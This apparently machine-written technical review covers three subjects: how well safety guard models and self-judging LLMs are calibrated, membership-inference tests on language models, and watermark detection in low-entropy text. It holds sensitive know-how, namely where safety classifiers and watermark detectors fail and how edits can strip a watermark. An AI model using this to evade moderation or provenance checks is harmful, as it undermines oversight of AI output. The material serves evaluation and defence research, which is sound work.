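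A high calibration error can come from underconfidence, when a model is right more often than its confidence implies, as well as from overconfidence. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 92.8 percent and a calibration error of 34.9 points. With an F1 score that high, at most about 13 percent of its verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures cover the same prompts, at least 21 points must come from underconfidence.

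Liu and colleagues tried to correct the scores without retraining the guard model. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled examples. Contextual calibration runs the model on a blank input to measure its bias toward one label, then corrects for that bias. With two labels, it subtracts the blank input's log-odds from those of every case. The table gives average calibration errors in percentage points.

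| Guard model and task | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, replies | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| MD-Judge, replies | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Contextual calibration can increase calibration error because it shifts the score of every prompt by the same amount. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5 percent chance of being safe, so the correction adds 5.3 to the log-odds of "unsafe" for every prompt. This raises a 1 percent chance of being unsafe to 67 percent. The correction reduced WildGuard's calibration error from 6.3 to 0.1 points on a set of harmful requests, but raised it from 33.8 to 58.7 on OpenAI's moderation data.

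Neither repair changes the order of cases by p(unsafe), so the AUROC stays the same.

The probability can also depend heavily on the prompt when the model is supposed to judge the reply. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reply with a blank, Llama Guard 3 rated it 62.9 percent likely to be safe on average after harmless prompts and 16.4 percent after harmful ones. Measuring the probability more precisely would not correct this error.

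In July 2026, Hu's *Safety-Flag* compared six general-purpose models with four guard models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, and the temperatures that best corrected this ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9, a stated probability of 0.9999 becomes about 0.74. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error to between a third and a sixth of the original, a far larger reduction than in the earlier study by Liu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one dataset and applied it to the rest.

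Although the scores were overconfident, they still helped rank answers by how likely they were to be wrong. Sending the least confident half of the items to a human reviewer lowered the average error rate on the remaining half from 26 to 15 percent. For all six general-purpose models, token probabilities gave a better ranking than the model's stated confidence or the agreement among its repeated answers.

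The gain from review depended on the model. Gemma 2 9B's error rate fell from 17.3 to 8.4 percent, while OLMo 2 7B's was still 24.7 percent after review. OLMo had the best calibration of the five models in the main ranking, yet it missed 54 percent of harmful items. The guard models were better calibrated on average, but ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, many of them outside the four types of harm it covers. A low calibration error is therefore not enough reason to choose a model as a moderator.

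### How many different scores remain near the endpoints

One audit examined in detail what saturation does to a verdict score. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and then judge their own answers. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The score for each answer was

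p(YES) = P(yes tokens) / (P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens)),

where each probability is a sum over the different spellings of the word. The last column of the table gives the AUROC first with the plain verdict and then with p(YES).

| Model and test | Scores within 0.02 of 0 or 1 | Distinct scores | Largest tie | Tie at 5% cutoff | AUROC, verdict → probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 1,270 of 1,319 (96%) | 144 | 64 | 2 | 0.703 → 0.848 |
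| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 1,260 of 1,319 (96%) | 137 | 58 | 2 | 0.582 → 0.873 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 977 of 1,307 (75%) | 688 | 17 | 1 | 0.545 → 0.697 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 4,654 of 4,883 (95%) | 418 | 173 | 1 | 0.602 → 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 4,408 of 4,949 (89%) | 668 | 162 | 1 | 0.614 → 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 3,039 of 4,466 (68%) | 1,686 | 74 | 1 | 0.522 → 0.696 |

Between 68 and 96 percent of the scores were within 0.02 of either 0 or 1, but relatively few were exactly the same as one another. When the lowest-scoring 5 percent of answers were sent to review, no more than two answers shared the cutoff score. Across all the review budgets in the audit, the largest tie at a cutoff had 56 answers. Crowding near 0 and 1 therefore makes the scores hard to read as probabilities, but they can still be used to rank answers.

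The small number of distinct values on GSM8K may be partly due to coarse logits. For example, log-odds between −10 and 10 in steps of 0.125 can take only 161 values. Gulati and Wunder did not test this explanation, and the result varies by model, since there were more distinct values for Llama.

Using the probability instead of the verdict raised the AUROC by 0.15 to 0.29. A plain verdict only sorts answers into two groups, so its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. The probability also ranks the answers within each group. On GSM8K, Qwen's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.582, only slightly better than guessing, while the probabilities behind them reached 0.873.

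Limiting the list to the 20 most likely tokens changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001 in every test. Both words were missing for at most seven of 4,883 answers. The prompt asked for one of the two words, so they were nearly always near the top of the list. This result is reassuring for verdict scores but does not carry over to the lie detector, which needs both words on each of its questions.

The audit also checked which tokens should count as "yes" or "no". A loose rule that accepted any token starting with "no" matched 765 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, including "not" and "November". Requiring an exact match changed the AUROC by at most 0.0011, because the extra tokens had little probability at the answer position.

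### Handling ties at a cutoff

A review budget can run out in the middle of a group of answers with the same score. Suppose a team can review 50 answers. Thirty have scores below the cutoff, and 200 share the cutoff score, of which 20 are errors. The team has 20 slots left for the tied group. If it chooses at random, it will catch on average

20 × 20/200 = 2

of these errors. A computer program that sorts the answers by score will instead take whichever tied answers come first in the file. If the file happens to list errors first, the program catches all 20, and if it lists them last, it catches none. Neither result measures the quality of the score.

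Gulati and Wunder therefore calculate the average over all random choices. If W is the total number of errors, W₍below₎ the number below the cutoff, and the tied group has G answers with W₍tied₎ errors, then j remaining slots give an expected recall, or share of errors caught, of

recall = (W₍below₎ + j · W₍tied₎ / G) / W.

If the 30 lower-scoring answers contain 12 errors and the whole set contains 40, the expected recall is (12 + 2)/40, or 35 percent. A program could report anything from 30 to 80 percent, depending on the order of the answers in the file.

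The formula gives a fair average for an evaluation, but a single random draw can differ from it. In the example, a draw has about an 11 percent chance of catching none of the 20 tied errors. A team should also not replace the budget with a rule such as "review everything at or below the cutoff score", which would send 230 answers to review instead of 50.

Breaking ties at random makes the evaluation fair, but it doesn't make the score more informative. Recalculating the log-odds from the logits can separate tied answers only if rounding caused the tie.

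### What activations add to the verdict

Gulati and Wunder also trained a probe on the model's internal activations at the position where it gives its verdict. The probe used the 32 attention heads (small units within the model's layers) that best separated right from wrong answers in the training data. It averaged the scores of five small neural networks. Unlike p(YES), it needed thousands of answers labelled as right or wrong.

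The table shows the share of errors each method found when it could review only 5 percent of the answers. The last three columns give AUROC for p(YES), a probe trained on the same dataset, and a probe trained on the other dataset.

| Model and test | Errors found, p(YES) → probe | AUROC, p(YES) | Probe, same dataset | Probe, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 26.3% → 48.7% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
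| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 30.8% → 40.2% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 12.0% → 22.7% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 20.0% → 25.4% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 15.7% → 17.0% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8.0% → 10.1% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

When trained on data from the same dataset, the probe found more errors in all six tests. Its lead looks small for Llama on MATH because 49.4 percent of the answers were wrong, so reviewing 5 percent of all answers could find at most 10.1 percent of the errors. The probe came close to that limit, which means nearly every answer it selected was wrong.

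Qwen's results on GSM8K show why AUROC can mislead someone with a small budget. The probe's AUROC was slightly lower than that of p(YES), yet it found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Gulati and Wunder prove that

average recall over all budgets = π/2 + (1 − π) · AUROC,

where π is the share of answers that are wrong. AUROC thus gives a budget of 80 percent as much weight as one of 5 percent. The probe ranked the most suspicious answers better and the rest slightly worse.

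The probe mostly lost its advantage when the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other. Its AUROC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than that of a probe trained on the target dataset, and p(YES) did better in five of the six tests. The runs on the two datasets also used different number formats for the model's weights and different maximum answer lengths, so the drop could be due to the new problems, the new setup, or both.

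Part of the difficulty may be that the probe learns how an answer's surface features relate to its correctness. A detector that used only seven surface features, including length and the number of arithmetic symbols, lost at most 0.030 in AUROC between datasets. Removing the influence of these features from the activations did not help the probe generalize. When trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, the adjusted probe did worse than the original for all three models, and for Llama its AUROC fell to 0.448.

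Gulati and Wunder also tested the probe and p(YES) as ways to choose which answers to recompute. They used each score to select the most doubtful 10 percent of GSM8K answers, then replaced each selected answer with a majority vote among five new attempts. For Llama, accuracy was 1.22 percentage points higher with the probe than with p(YES). For Gemma, whose own judgements were more reliable, accuracy was the same with both. Recomputing a doubtful answer is worthwhile only if new attempts are likely to correct it, and neither score predicts that.

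These results do not establish that activations generally contain more information than output probabilities. The probe was trained on labelled examples, which p(YES) does not use, and a classifier trained on several output measures might close part of the gap. Gulati and Wunder recommend p(YES) when no labelled answers are available, because it needs no training that could fail to transfer.

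## Can a membership test tell training data from text that is merely easy to predict?

A membership test can tell training data from predictable text only if it measures how much training on a text changed the model's predictions of it. Low loss alone doesn't measure this, because a model predicts both memorized and ordinary predictable text well. Comparing the model with others that never saw the text works much better. But even the strongest tests are only moderately accurate on pretrained language models.

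### Privacy audits and contamination checks

Using a membership test, known as membership inference, can reveal private information. If a hospital trains a model on records from a study of one disease, anyone who can show that a patient's record was included learns that the patient probably has the disease.

Developers run membership tests on their own models to measure such leaks. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes the use of these tests in audits of differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any single example. The auditor adds test examples, called canaries, to the training data, then tries to distinguish them from similar examples that were left out. The success rate gives a lower bound on the leak. A weak test gives a loose bound, which can make a model look more private than it is.

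A contamination check tests whether benchmark questions were in the training data. If they were, the model's benchmark score may overstate its ability. A false positive can therefore discredit a valid score.

### Why low loss is not enough

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.999 to each digit of a customer number it has memorized and to each number in a counting sequence that was never in its training data. The average loss is 0.001 nats for both texts, so no loss threshold can separate them. A second model that never saw the customer number would give each digit a probability of about 0.1, a loss of 2.3 nats, but would still predict the counting sequence almost perfectly. The large difference between the two models' losses on the customer number is therefore evidence that the first model was trained on it.

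Carlini and colleagues measured the problem on an image classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members. Among the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, the guess "member" was right only 48 percent of the time. Guessing "non-member" for the 1 percent with the highest loss was right every time. The loss test was therefore good at ruling out membership but no better than chance at confirming it.

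Training a model on some texts also lowers its loss on similar texts it has not seen. Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on half of a set of clinical notes. Its perplexity fell from 51.9 to 7.7 on those notes and from 52.3 to 11.9 on the others. On a logarithmic scale, the improvement on the unseen notes was about three quarters of the improvement on the training notes, so about that share came from learning what clinical notes are like in general.

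### Comparing models trained with and without the example

The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues estimates what the target model's score would be in each case:

1. Train many shadow models, which imitate the target, on random halves of a dataset. Each example is then in the training data of half the models. Most of their experiments used 256.
2. Record the log-odds that each shadow model gives to the example's correct label.
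3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the example and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. Compute the target model's score s, and divide the height of the first curve at s by the height of the second:

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out).

A ratio well above 1 is evidence of membership. The target model gives both invented examples in the table a probability of 0.9985, or log-odds of 6.5. All the curves have a standard deviation of 1.

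| Example | Mean with the example | Mean without it | Ratio at 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 7.0 | 4.0 | 20 |
| Easy to predict | 6.5 | 6.3 | 1.02 |

The second example could well have been in the training data, but the test cannot show this because training on the example barely changes its score. If the two curves coincide, the score provides no evidence of membership, however precisely it is computed.

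The attack uses log-odds because bell curves fit them well. Probabilities cluster near 1 and losses near 0, so their distributions are lopsided. In a version of the attack that needs only models trained without the example, comparing the example's loss with its average loss under those models identified 1.3 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Switching to log-odds raised this to 4.7 percent. With a single threshold for all examples, the switch raised it only from 0.0 to 0.1 percent, because converting to log-odds preserves the order of the scores and can help only by separating ties.

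The full attack, which also scored shifted and mirrored copies of each image, identified 8.4 percent of members. The attack identified 1.4 percent on a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 passes over Wikipedia text, compared with 0.1 percent for the low-loss test.

### Two formulas for the same score

Carlini and colleagues compare two ways to compute log-odds from probabilities. The first is

log p − log(1 − p),

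and the second is

log p − log Σ p_j, summed over all the other labels j.

The two formulas are mathematically identical because the other probabilities add up to 1 − p. On a computer, the first formula fails near certainty because p may have been rounded to 1. The second adds small numbers that the computer stored separately and accurately. The table gives the calculated results in FP32.

| True probability | Stored value of p | First formula | Second formula |
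|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 10⁻⁶ | just below 1 | 13.80 | 13.82 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁹ | exactly 1 | infinite | 20.72 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹² | exactly 1 | infinite | 27.63 |

Carlini and colleagues add a small constant inside each logarithm to avoid infinities. If the constant were 10⁻¹², the first formula would return 27.63 for both of the last two rows. That number comes from the constant and contains no information about the model.

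A few such values can distort a fitted bell curve. Suppose the true log-odds across shadow models have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Then p rounds to 1 in about 6 percent of the models, and the first formula returns 27.63 for those models. This raises the fitted standard deviation to about 3.3, which makes the curve much too wide for the other 94 percent.

Carlini and colleagues found the second formula more stable at very high confidence. Across all the scores they compared, AUROC stayed between 0.68 and 0.72, but the share of members identified at low false-positive rates differed by orders of magnitude. The comparison also included plain probabilities and losses, so rounding explains only part of that difference.

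The second formula requires the probabilities of all labels. If the logits are available, Carlini and colleagues recommend subtracting the largest other logit from the correct label's logit. This simpler score performed about as well.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) analyse how much an attacker can learn from different model outputs in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*. They treat the full list of probabilities as the most revealing, the correct label's probability as less so, and a set of plausible labels without probabilities as the least. In exact arithmetic, an attacker could compute the log-odds from the correct label's probability alone. Once that probability rounds to 1, the log-odds can be computed only from the other labels' probabilities.

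A language model predicts many tokens per text, so a test must combine their scores. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, obtained an AUROC of 0.678 with the loss and 0.576 with logits averaged over the text. Log-odds depend on the differences between logits, not on their average size, so this result does not show whether log-odds would help.

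### Tests that discard confident tokens

Another approach is to ignore the tokens that nearly any model would predict. Min-K%, published in 2024, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text, for example the lowest 20 percent. A high average suggests that the text was in the training data, because a model that was not trained on it should assign low probability to at least some of its words.

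Its 2025 successor, Min-K%++, first compares each token with the alternatives at the same position:

z = (log p − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. The test then averages z over the least likely tokens.

Near-certain positions can still distort this score. If there are only two candidates, with probabilities of 0.999999 and 0.000001, the formula gives z = 0.001 for the first and z = −1,000 for the second. One typing error in a predictable word could therefore outweigh all the other positions in the average. Real distributions have many candidates and may give less extreme values.

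HT-MIA, a test by Jawad and colleagues, combines the selection of unlikely tokens with a comparison to a reference model, normally the same model before fine-tuning. It selects the 20% of tokens with the lowest probabilities under the fine-tuned model, with a minimum of 20 tokens and a maximum of 30. It calculates the share of these tokens that are more likely under the fine-tuned model than under the reference model. The test ignores the size of each difference, so one extreme value cannot dominate the result.

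They tested it on real and synthetic clinical notes, Wikipedia articles and film reviews. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a model on a random half of the texts and used the other half as non-members. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-0.6B. The loss ratio is the fine-tuned model's loss divided by the reference model's loss, both computed over every token.

| Dataset | Low loss | Min-K%++ | Loss ratio | HT-MIA |
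|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Clinical Notes | 0.810 | 0.765 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Asclepius (synthetic clinical notes) | 0.632 | 0.610 | 0.682 | 0.731 |
| Wikipedia | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.837 | 0.910 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.894 | 0.816 | 0.974 | 0.947 |

Min-K%++ did worse than plain loss on three of the four datasets, while both tests that use a reference model did better than plain loss on all four. Discarding confident tokens therefore can't replace comparison with another model.

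An experiment with GPT-2 on the first set of clinical notes measured separately the effects of comparing the model with a reference model and of using only unlikely tokens. The low-loss test had an AUROC of 0.624. Counting improvements over the reference model across all tokens gave 0.685, and limiting the count to the least likely 40 percent gave 0.703. Limiting the tokens mattered more at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, where using the least likely 10 percent instead of all tokens raised the share of members identified from 2.7 to 7.0 percent.

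Selecting too few tokens creates tied scores. With five tokens, the score can take only six values, and the test identified at most 0.05 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. In examples from Qwen, about 70 percent of the selected tokens became more likely even in non-member texts. If tokens were independent, roughly 17 percent of non-members would then get a perfect score with five tokens, well above the 1 percent false-positive rate, but only about 0.08 percent would with 20.

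Jawad and colleagues also checked whether log-probabilities work better than probabilities. The AUROC was 0.8845 with log-probabilities and 0.8843 with probabilities. The two scores should be identical, because taking a logarithm never changes which of two probabilities is larger. The researchers attribute the difference to rounding when the two models' probabilities are nearly equal.

The check covers only the least likely tokens, so it provides little evidence about tokens the model predicts with near certainty. If the fine-tuned model gave a token a probability of 1 − 10⁻⁹ and the reference model gave it 1 − 10⁻⁸, FP32 would round both to 1, and HT-MIA would record no improvement. In a text that the model has memorized completely, this rounding could affect even the least likely tokens.

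The AUROC of 0.884 also depends on the training run. Two more runs with different random seeds gave 0.828 and 0.827, though HT-MIA still ranked first among the five tests compared. Two newer methods, EZ-MIA and WBC, often did better than HT-MIA, especially at low false-positive rates. EZ-MIA, which ignores tokens that the model predicts correctly, had an AUROC of 0.898 on the same clinical notes.

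The results on larger models cover only the synthetic notes, where HT-MIA had an AUROC of 0.741 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.774 for one with 70 billion.

Differentially private fine-tuning can remove the membership signal while preserving some of what the model learned. In a separate three-pass experiment with GPT-2, it reduced the AUROC of HT-MIA from 0.82 to about 0.50. At the weakest privacy setting, perplexity was 26.6 on members and 26.7 on non-members. Both are about half the original model's perplexity, but more than double the 11.9 that ordinary fine-tuning reached on non-members.

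### Results on pretrained language models

Pretraining makes membership harder to detect, because the model typically sees each text only once among millions. Hayes and colleagues ran the largest likelihood-ratio attack so far on pretrained language models. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, equivalent to shadow models, on web text. These had 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and each attack used 128 of them. The researchers chose the member texts by random sampling.

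With one pass through the data and about 20 training tokens per parameter, AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across model sizes. It did not rise steadily with size, and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Repeating the data made membership easier to detect in a 140-million-parameter model, where AUROC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

These models are small by current standards, and training 128 copies of a frontier model for a single audit is not feasible. Rita and colleagues try to avoid training extra models for image classifiers. They use the target model to score images similar to the one being tested, and these scores replace those from models trained without that image. The similar images must not be too close to the original, because a model that has memorized the original can give them higher scores too.

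Some earlier papers reported AUROCs of about 0.8 on pretrained language models with tests that used much less compute. As Hayes and colleagues explain, these studies treated texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer texts as non-members, so the two groups also differed in topic and vocabulary. A program that searched for mentions of recent events could separate them without querying the model. When researchers drew members and non-members from the same source, the low-compute tests often did barely better than guessing.

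The fine-tuning results in the previous table avoid this problem because Jawad and colleagues split each dataset at random. Their test detects membership in the fine-tuning set, but they did not rule out that some texts were already in the models' pretraining data, so a "non-member" may still be a text the model has seen.

Hayes and colleagues also measured the effect of coarse scores. A competing method, RMIA, scores a text by the share of comparison texts that it beats, so 10,000 comparison texts allow only about 10,000 different scores. With 10,000 texts and a strict rule for what counts as beating one, RMIA identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, although its AUROC hardly changed. With 300,000 comparison texts, it could again identify members at that rate.

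### How many flagged texts were really in the training data?

Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, but in practice members are often rare. Among the 1,000 texts with the highest scores in one test by Hayes and colleagues, 713 were members. If only 1 percent of the candidate texts had been members, and the scores within each group had stayed the same, just 2.4 percent of the texts the test flagged would have been members.

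*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem on image and tabular classifiers. The auditor had to set the threshold using shadow models alone, since an outsider does not know which examples the target model was trained on. The actual false-positive rate then differed from the intended one. When at most 10 percent of the candidates were members, the share of flagged examples that were actually members often fell substantially from near 100 percent.

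The attack also became weaker when developers used standard methods to reduce overfitting, which made the models less overconfident on their training examples. High confidence helps a membership test only if the model is more confident on training examples than on other examples. If the model is equally confident about everything, the test produces false positives.

Retraining with a different random seed changed which examples the test flagged at very low false-positive rates, although the ranking of all examples was more stable. Jebreel and colleagues therefore caution against using one run to identify a small group of vulnerable records. For routine monitoring, they suggest the ratio of test loss to training loss, which tracked the attack's success closely and requires no shadow models.

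### Access to the necessary probabilities

All the tests in the table below need probabilities for text the auditor supplies, so they cannot run directly on commercial interfaces that return log-probabilities only for text the model generates.

| Test | Needed from the target model | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss, Min-K% | Log-probability of every supplied token | None |
| Min-K%++ | Log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position | None |
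| Loss ratio | Log-probability of every supplied token | One reference model |
| HT-MIA | Probability of every supplied token | One reference model with a matching tokenizer |
| Likelihood-ratio attack on a language model | Loss on the supplied text | 128 in the tests by Hayes and colleagues |

The reference model must use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, as the model being tested, because HT-MIA compares the two models token by token. HT-MIA's AUROC on the Qwen model fell from 0.884 to 0.525 when the reference model came from another family, but only to 0.872 when it was a closely related Qwen model.

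Jawad and colleagues mention two methods that use no probabilities from the target model. SaMIA generates several continuations of a text and measures how many word sequences they share with the original. PETAL estimates the target model's probabilities from how similar tokens are in meaning.

An auditor could also try to recover the probabilities one token at a time, by sending the beginning of a text, requesting one more token and looking for the true next token among the 20 listed. A 500-token text would take about 500 requests, and a chat model might reply to the text instead of continuing it. The list would usually include the predictable tokens but often omit the surprising ones, which Min-K% and HT-MIA depend on.

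## Can a watermark be detected in text the model had almost no choice in writing?

A detector can find a watermark only through tokens where the model had a real choice, so a short text made up of near-certain tokens contains almost no evidence of one. Longer texts usually include some tokens where the model had a choice. Detectors that ignore or discount the near-certain tokens recover much of the signal lost by counting all tokens equally, but they need a model's probabilities.

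### The two main designs

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the green-list watermark in 2023. At each position, a secret key and the preceding token or tokens determine a random split of the vocabulary into green and red tokens, often half and half. The generator adds a constant δ, typically 2, to the logit of every green token before it samples. The detector recreates each split from the key. If G of the T tokens in a text are green, and a share γ of the vocabulary is green, the score is

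z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected in text written without the key. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in such text. In ordinary text, z exceeds 1.64 about 5 percent of the time, 2.33 about 1 percent and 3.09 about 0.1 percent, so these values serve as thresholds for those false-positive rates.

A sampling watermark leaves the probabilities alone and replaces the random draw. In the Gumbel-max version, which Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner proposed in 2023, the key and the preceding tokens give every candidate v a number R between 0 and 1. The generator picks the token with the largest value of

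R_v^(1/p_v),

where p_v is the token's probability. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.8 and the number 0.6, while token B has a probability of 0.2 and the number 0.9. A's value is 0.6^1.25 = 0.53 and B's is 0.9^5 = 0.59, so the generator picks B. Averaged over all keys, each token still wins exactly as often as its probability implies.

The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) for the tokens in the text. The average is 1 per token in text written without the key, and higher in watermarked text because the chosen tokens tend to have high values of R.

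### What certainty does to the signal

If A's probability in the last example were 0.999 and B's 0.001, B's value would be 0.9^1000, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, so A would win easily. The table shows the calculated effect of rising confidence on both designs. The second column assumes δ = 2 and the worst case for the token, in which it is red and all other tokens are green. The third column is the token's average detection score when the sampling watermark picks it.

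| Token's probability | After a boost of 2 to all rivals | Average sampling score (1 = no watermark) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.006 |
| 0.999 | 0.993 | 1.0006 |

When the model gives a token a probability of 0.999, the green list almost never changes its choice. The token is green or red by chance, as in text written by a person. Sander and colleagues show that, in the sampling design, a token the model is fully certain of has exactly the same score distribution as a token in unwatermarked text.

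Forced tokens also add noise to the count. Suppose the green share is one half, free tokens are green 80 percent of the time, and forced tokens are green 50 percent of the time.

| Text | Tokens counted | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 free tokens | All 200 | 160 | 8.5 |
| 40 free and 160 forced | All 200 | 112 | 1.7 |
| 40 free and 160 forced | The 40 free ones | 32 | 3.8 |

The mixed text has a surplus of 12 green tokens whether or not the detector counts the forced ones. Leaving out the forced tokens shrinks the standard deviation from 7.1 to 3.2, which raises z from 1.7 to 3.8. Better detection can therefore undo the drop from 3.8 to 1.7, but not the drop from 8.5 to 3.8, because the model made no choice at the other 160 tokens. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other weighting of the tokens would give a higher average z than 3.8 here.

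Both kinds of detector work better on longer texts. When a fifth of the tokens are free, a simple count needs a text of about 1,100 tokens to reach an average z of 4, while a detector that counts only the free tokens needs a text of about 220. If every token were free, 44 would be enough.

### The limit for any detector

A watermark that leaves the model's distribution unchanged is hard to detect in text the model had almost no choice in writing. Suppose a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.999, so it writes the same 50-token answer 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that the detector would flag any given text under at most 0.1 percent of possible keys. Even if the detector caught all the model's other answers, its overall detection rate would be about 5 percent.

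A green-list watermark can exceed this limit because it changes the text. In an example from *Who Wrote this Code?*, the boost made a model write "mean" where the program needed "sum", which broke the code. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, a watermark strong enough for an AUROC of 0.90 reduced the share of programs that passed their tests from 33.4 to 25.3 percent.

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) studies a stricter kind of watermark, which survives editing and which nobody can distinguish from ordinary output without the key. Such schemes steer the model's tokens to match a secret code word. They cannot steer a token that the model was bound to write, so that token may introduce an error into the code word.

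Earlier schemes of this kind that tolerate widespread edits needed many tokens with high entropy, and the entropy required of each grew with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The new scheme needs one bit per token, the entropy of a fair coin flip, from a fixed share of the tokens in a long enough passage. A token with a probability of 0.999 and a single alternative has only about 0.011 bits. Under a cryptographic assumption, the new scheme's watermark survives the random replacement of nearly half the tokens.

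Mazor and colleagues also explain why a watermark in one-bit tokens cannot survive every edit. Suppose a model writes a long series of "Zero" and "One", each with a probability of one half. An attacker who changes up to half of the words can produce half of all possible series. Either some of those changes remove the watermark, or the detector flags at least half of all random series.

Larger models may leave less room for a watermark because they are more certain of their tokens. A higher temperature gives the watermark more choices to influence. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), Fernandez, Sander and colleagues had Llama models rewrite working Python programs with a Gumbel-max watermark. The detection rates below are at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and cover only rewritten programs that still passed their tests.

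| Model size | Programs that passed, temperature 1.0 → 1.4 | Watermark detected, temperature 1.0 → 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 59% → 16% | 1% → 29% |
| 3 billion | 81% → 53% | 1% → 13% |
| 8 billion | 92% → 71% | 3% → 29% |
| 70 billion | 92% → 90% | 0% → 0% |

For the largest model, the median p-value (the chance that unwatermarked text would score at least as high) stayed near 0.4, compared with 0.5 for text with no watermark. These detection rates may be lower than for new code, because rewriting a program that is already in the prompt probably leaves the model less freedom. No watermark in the study had both a high detection rate and a high share of working programs.

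### Counting only the free tokens

SWEET, the method in *Who Wrote this Code?*, applies an entropy threshold twice. The generator boosts green tokens only where the entropy exceeds the threshold, and the detector counts only those positions:

z = (G_h − γT_h) / √(γ(1 − γ)T_h),

where T_h is the number of tokens above the threshold and G_h is how many of them are green. The researchers compared SWEET with the plain green-list method on code from StarCoder, an open model. For each method, they chose the settings with the best detection, allowing a loss of up to about 10 percent of the working programs. With false positives below 5 percent, SWEET raised the detection rate from 40.2 to 83.5 percent on HumanEval, from 17.8 to 59.0 percent on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and from 15.2 to 38.4 percent on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems. The advantage was not universal. On Java programs,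 plain green lists detected 51.8 percent and SWEET 45.7 percent.

In the same tests, the detector for a sampling watermark identified only 4.4 to 8.5 percent of the Python code generated at the low temperature normally used for code. Raising the temperature increased detection to between 33.0 and 42.7 percent, but the share of working HumanEval programs fell from 33.6 to 19.3 percent. Average log-probability, which can sometimes identify AI-written text that has no watermark, had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.57, where 0.5 is random guessing.

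Part of SWEET's gain comes from its generator, which does less damage to the code and can therefore use a stronger boost. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (EWD) isolates the effect of detection by applying three detectors to text from the same plain green-list generator. EWD gives each token a weight W and replaces the counts in the z-score with sums of weights:

z′ = (Σ W over green tokens − γ Σ W) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ W²).

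If every weight is 1, this is the plain z-score. If the weights are 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, it is SWEET's. EWD bases its weights on a quantity called spike entropy,

SE = Σ p_v / (1 + τp_v),

summed over the vocabulary, with τ a constant. The simplest version of the weight is SE minus its minimum value, so a fully certain token has no weight. The table gives the share of StarCoder's watermarked code that each detector found.

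| Detector | HumanEval, 1% false positives | HumanEval, 5% | MBPP, 1% | MBPP, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 33.1% | 41.4% | 11.5% | 34.8% |
| SWEET's threshold | 45.5% | 66.7% | 40.9% | 65.0% |
| EWD's weights | 46.6% | 69.2% | 56.7% | 74.4% |

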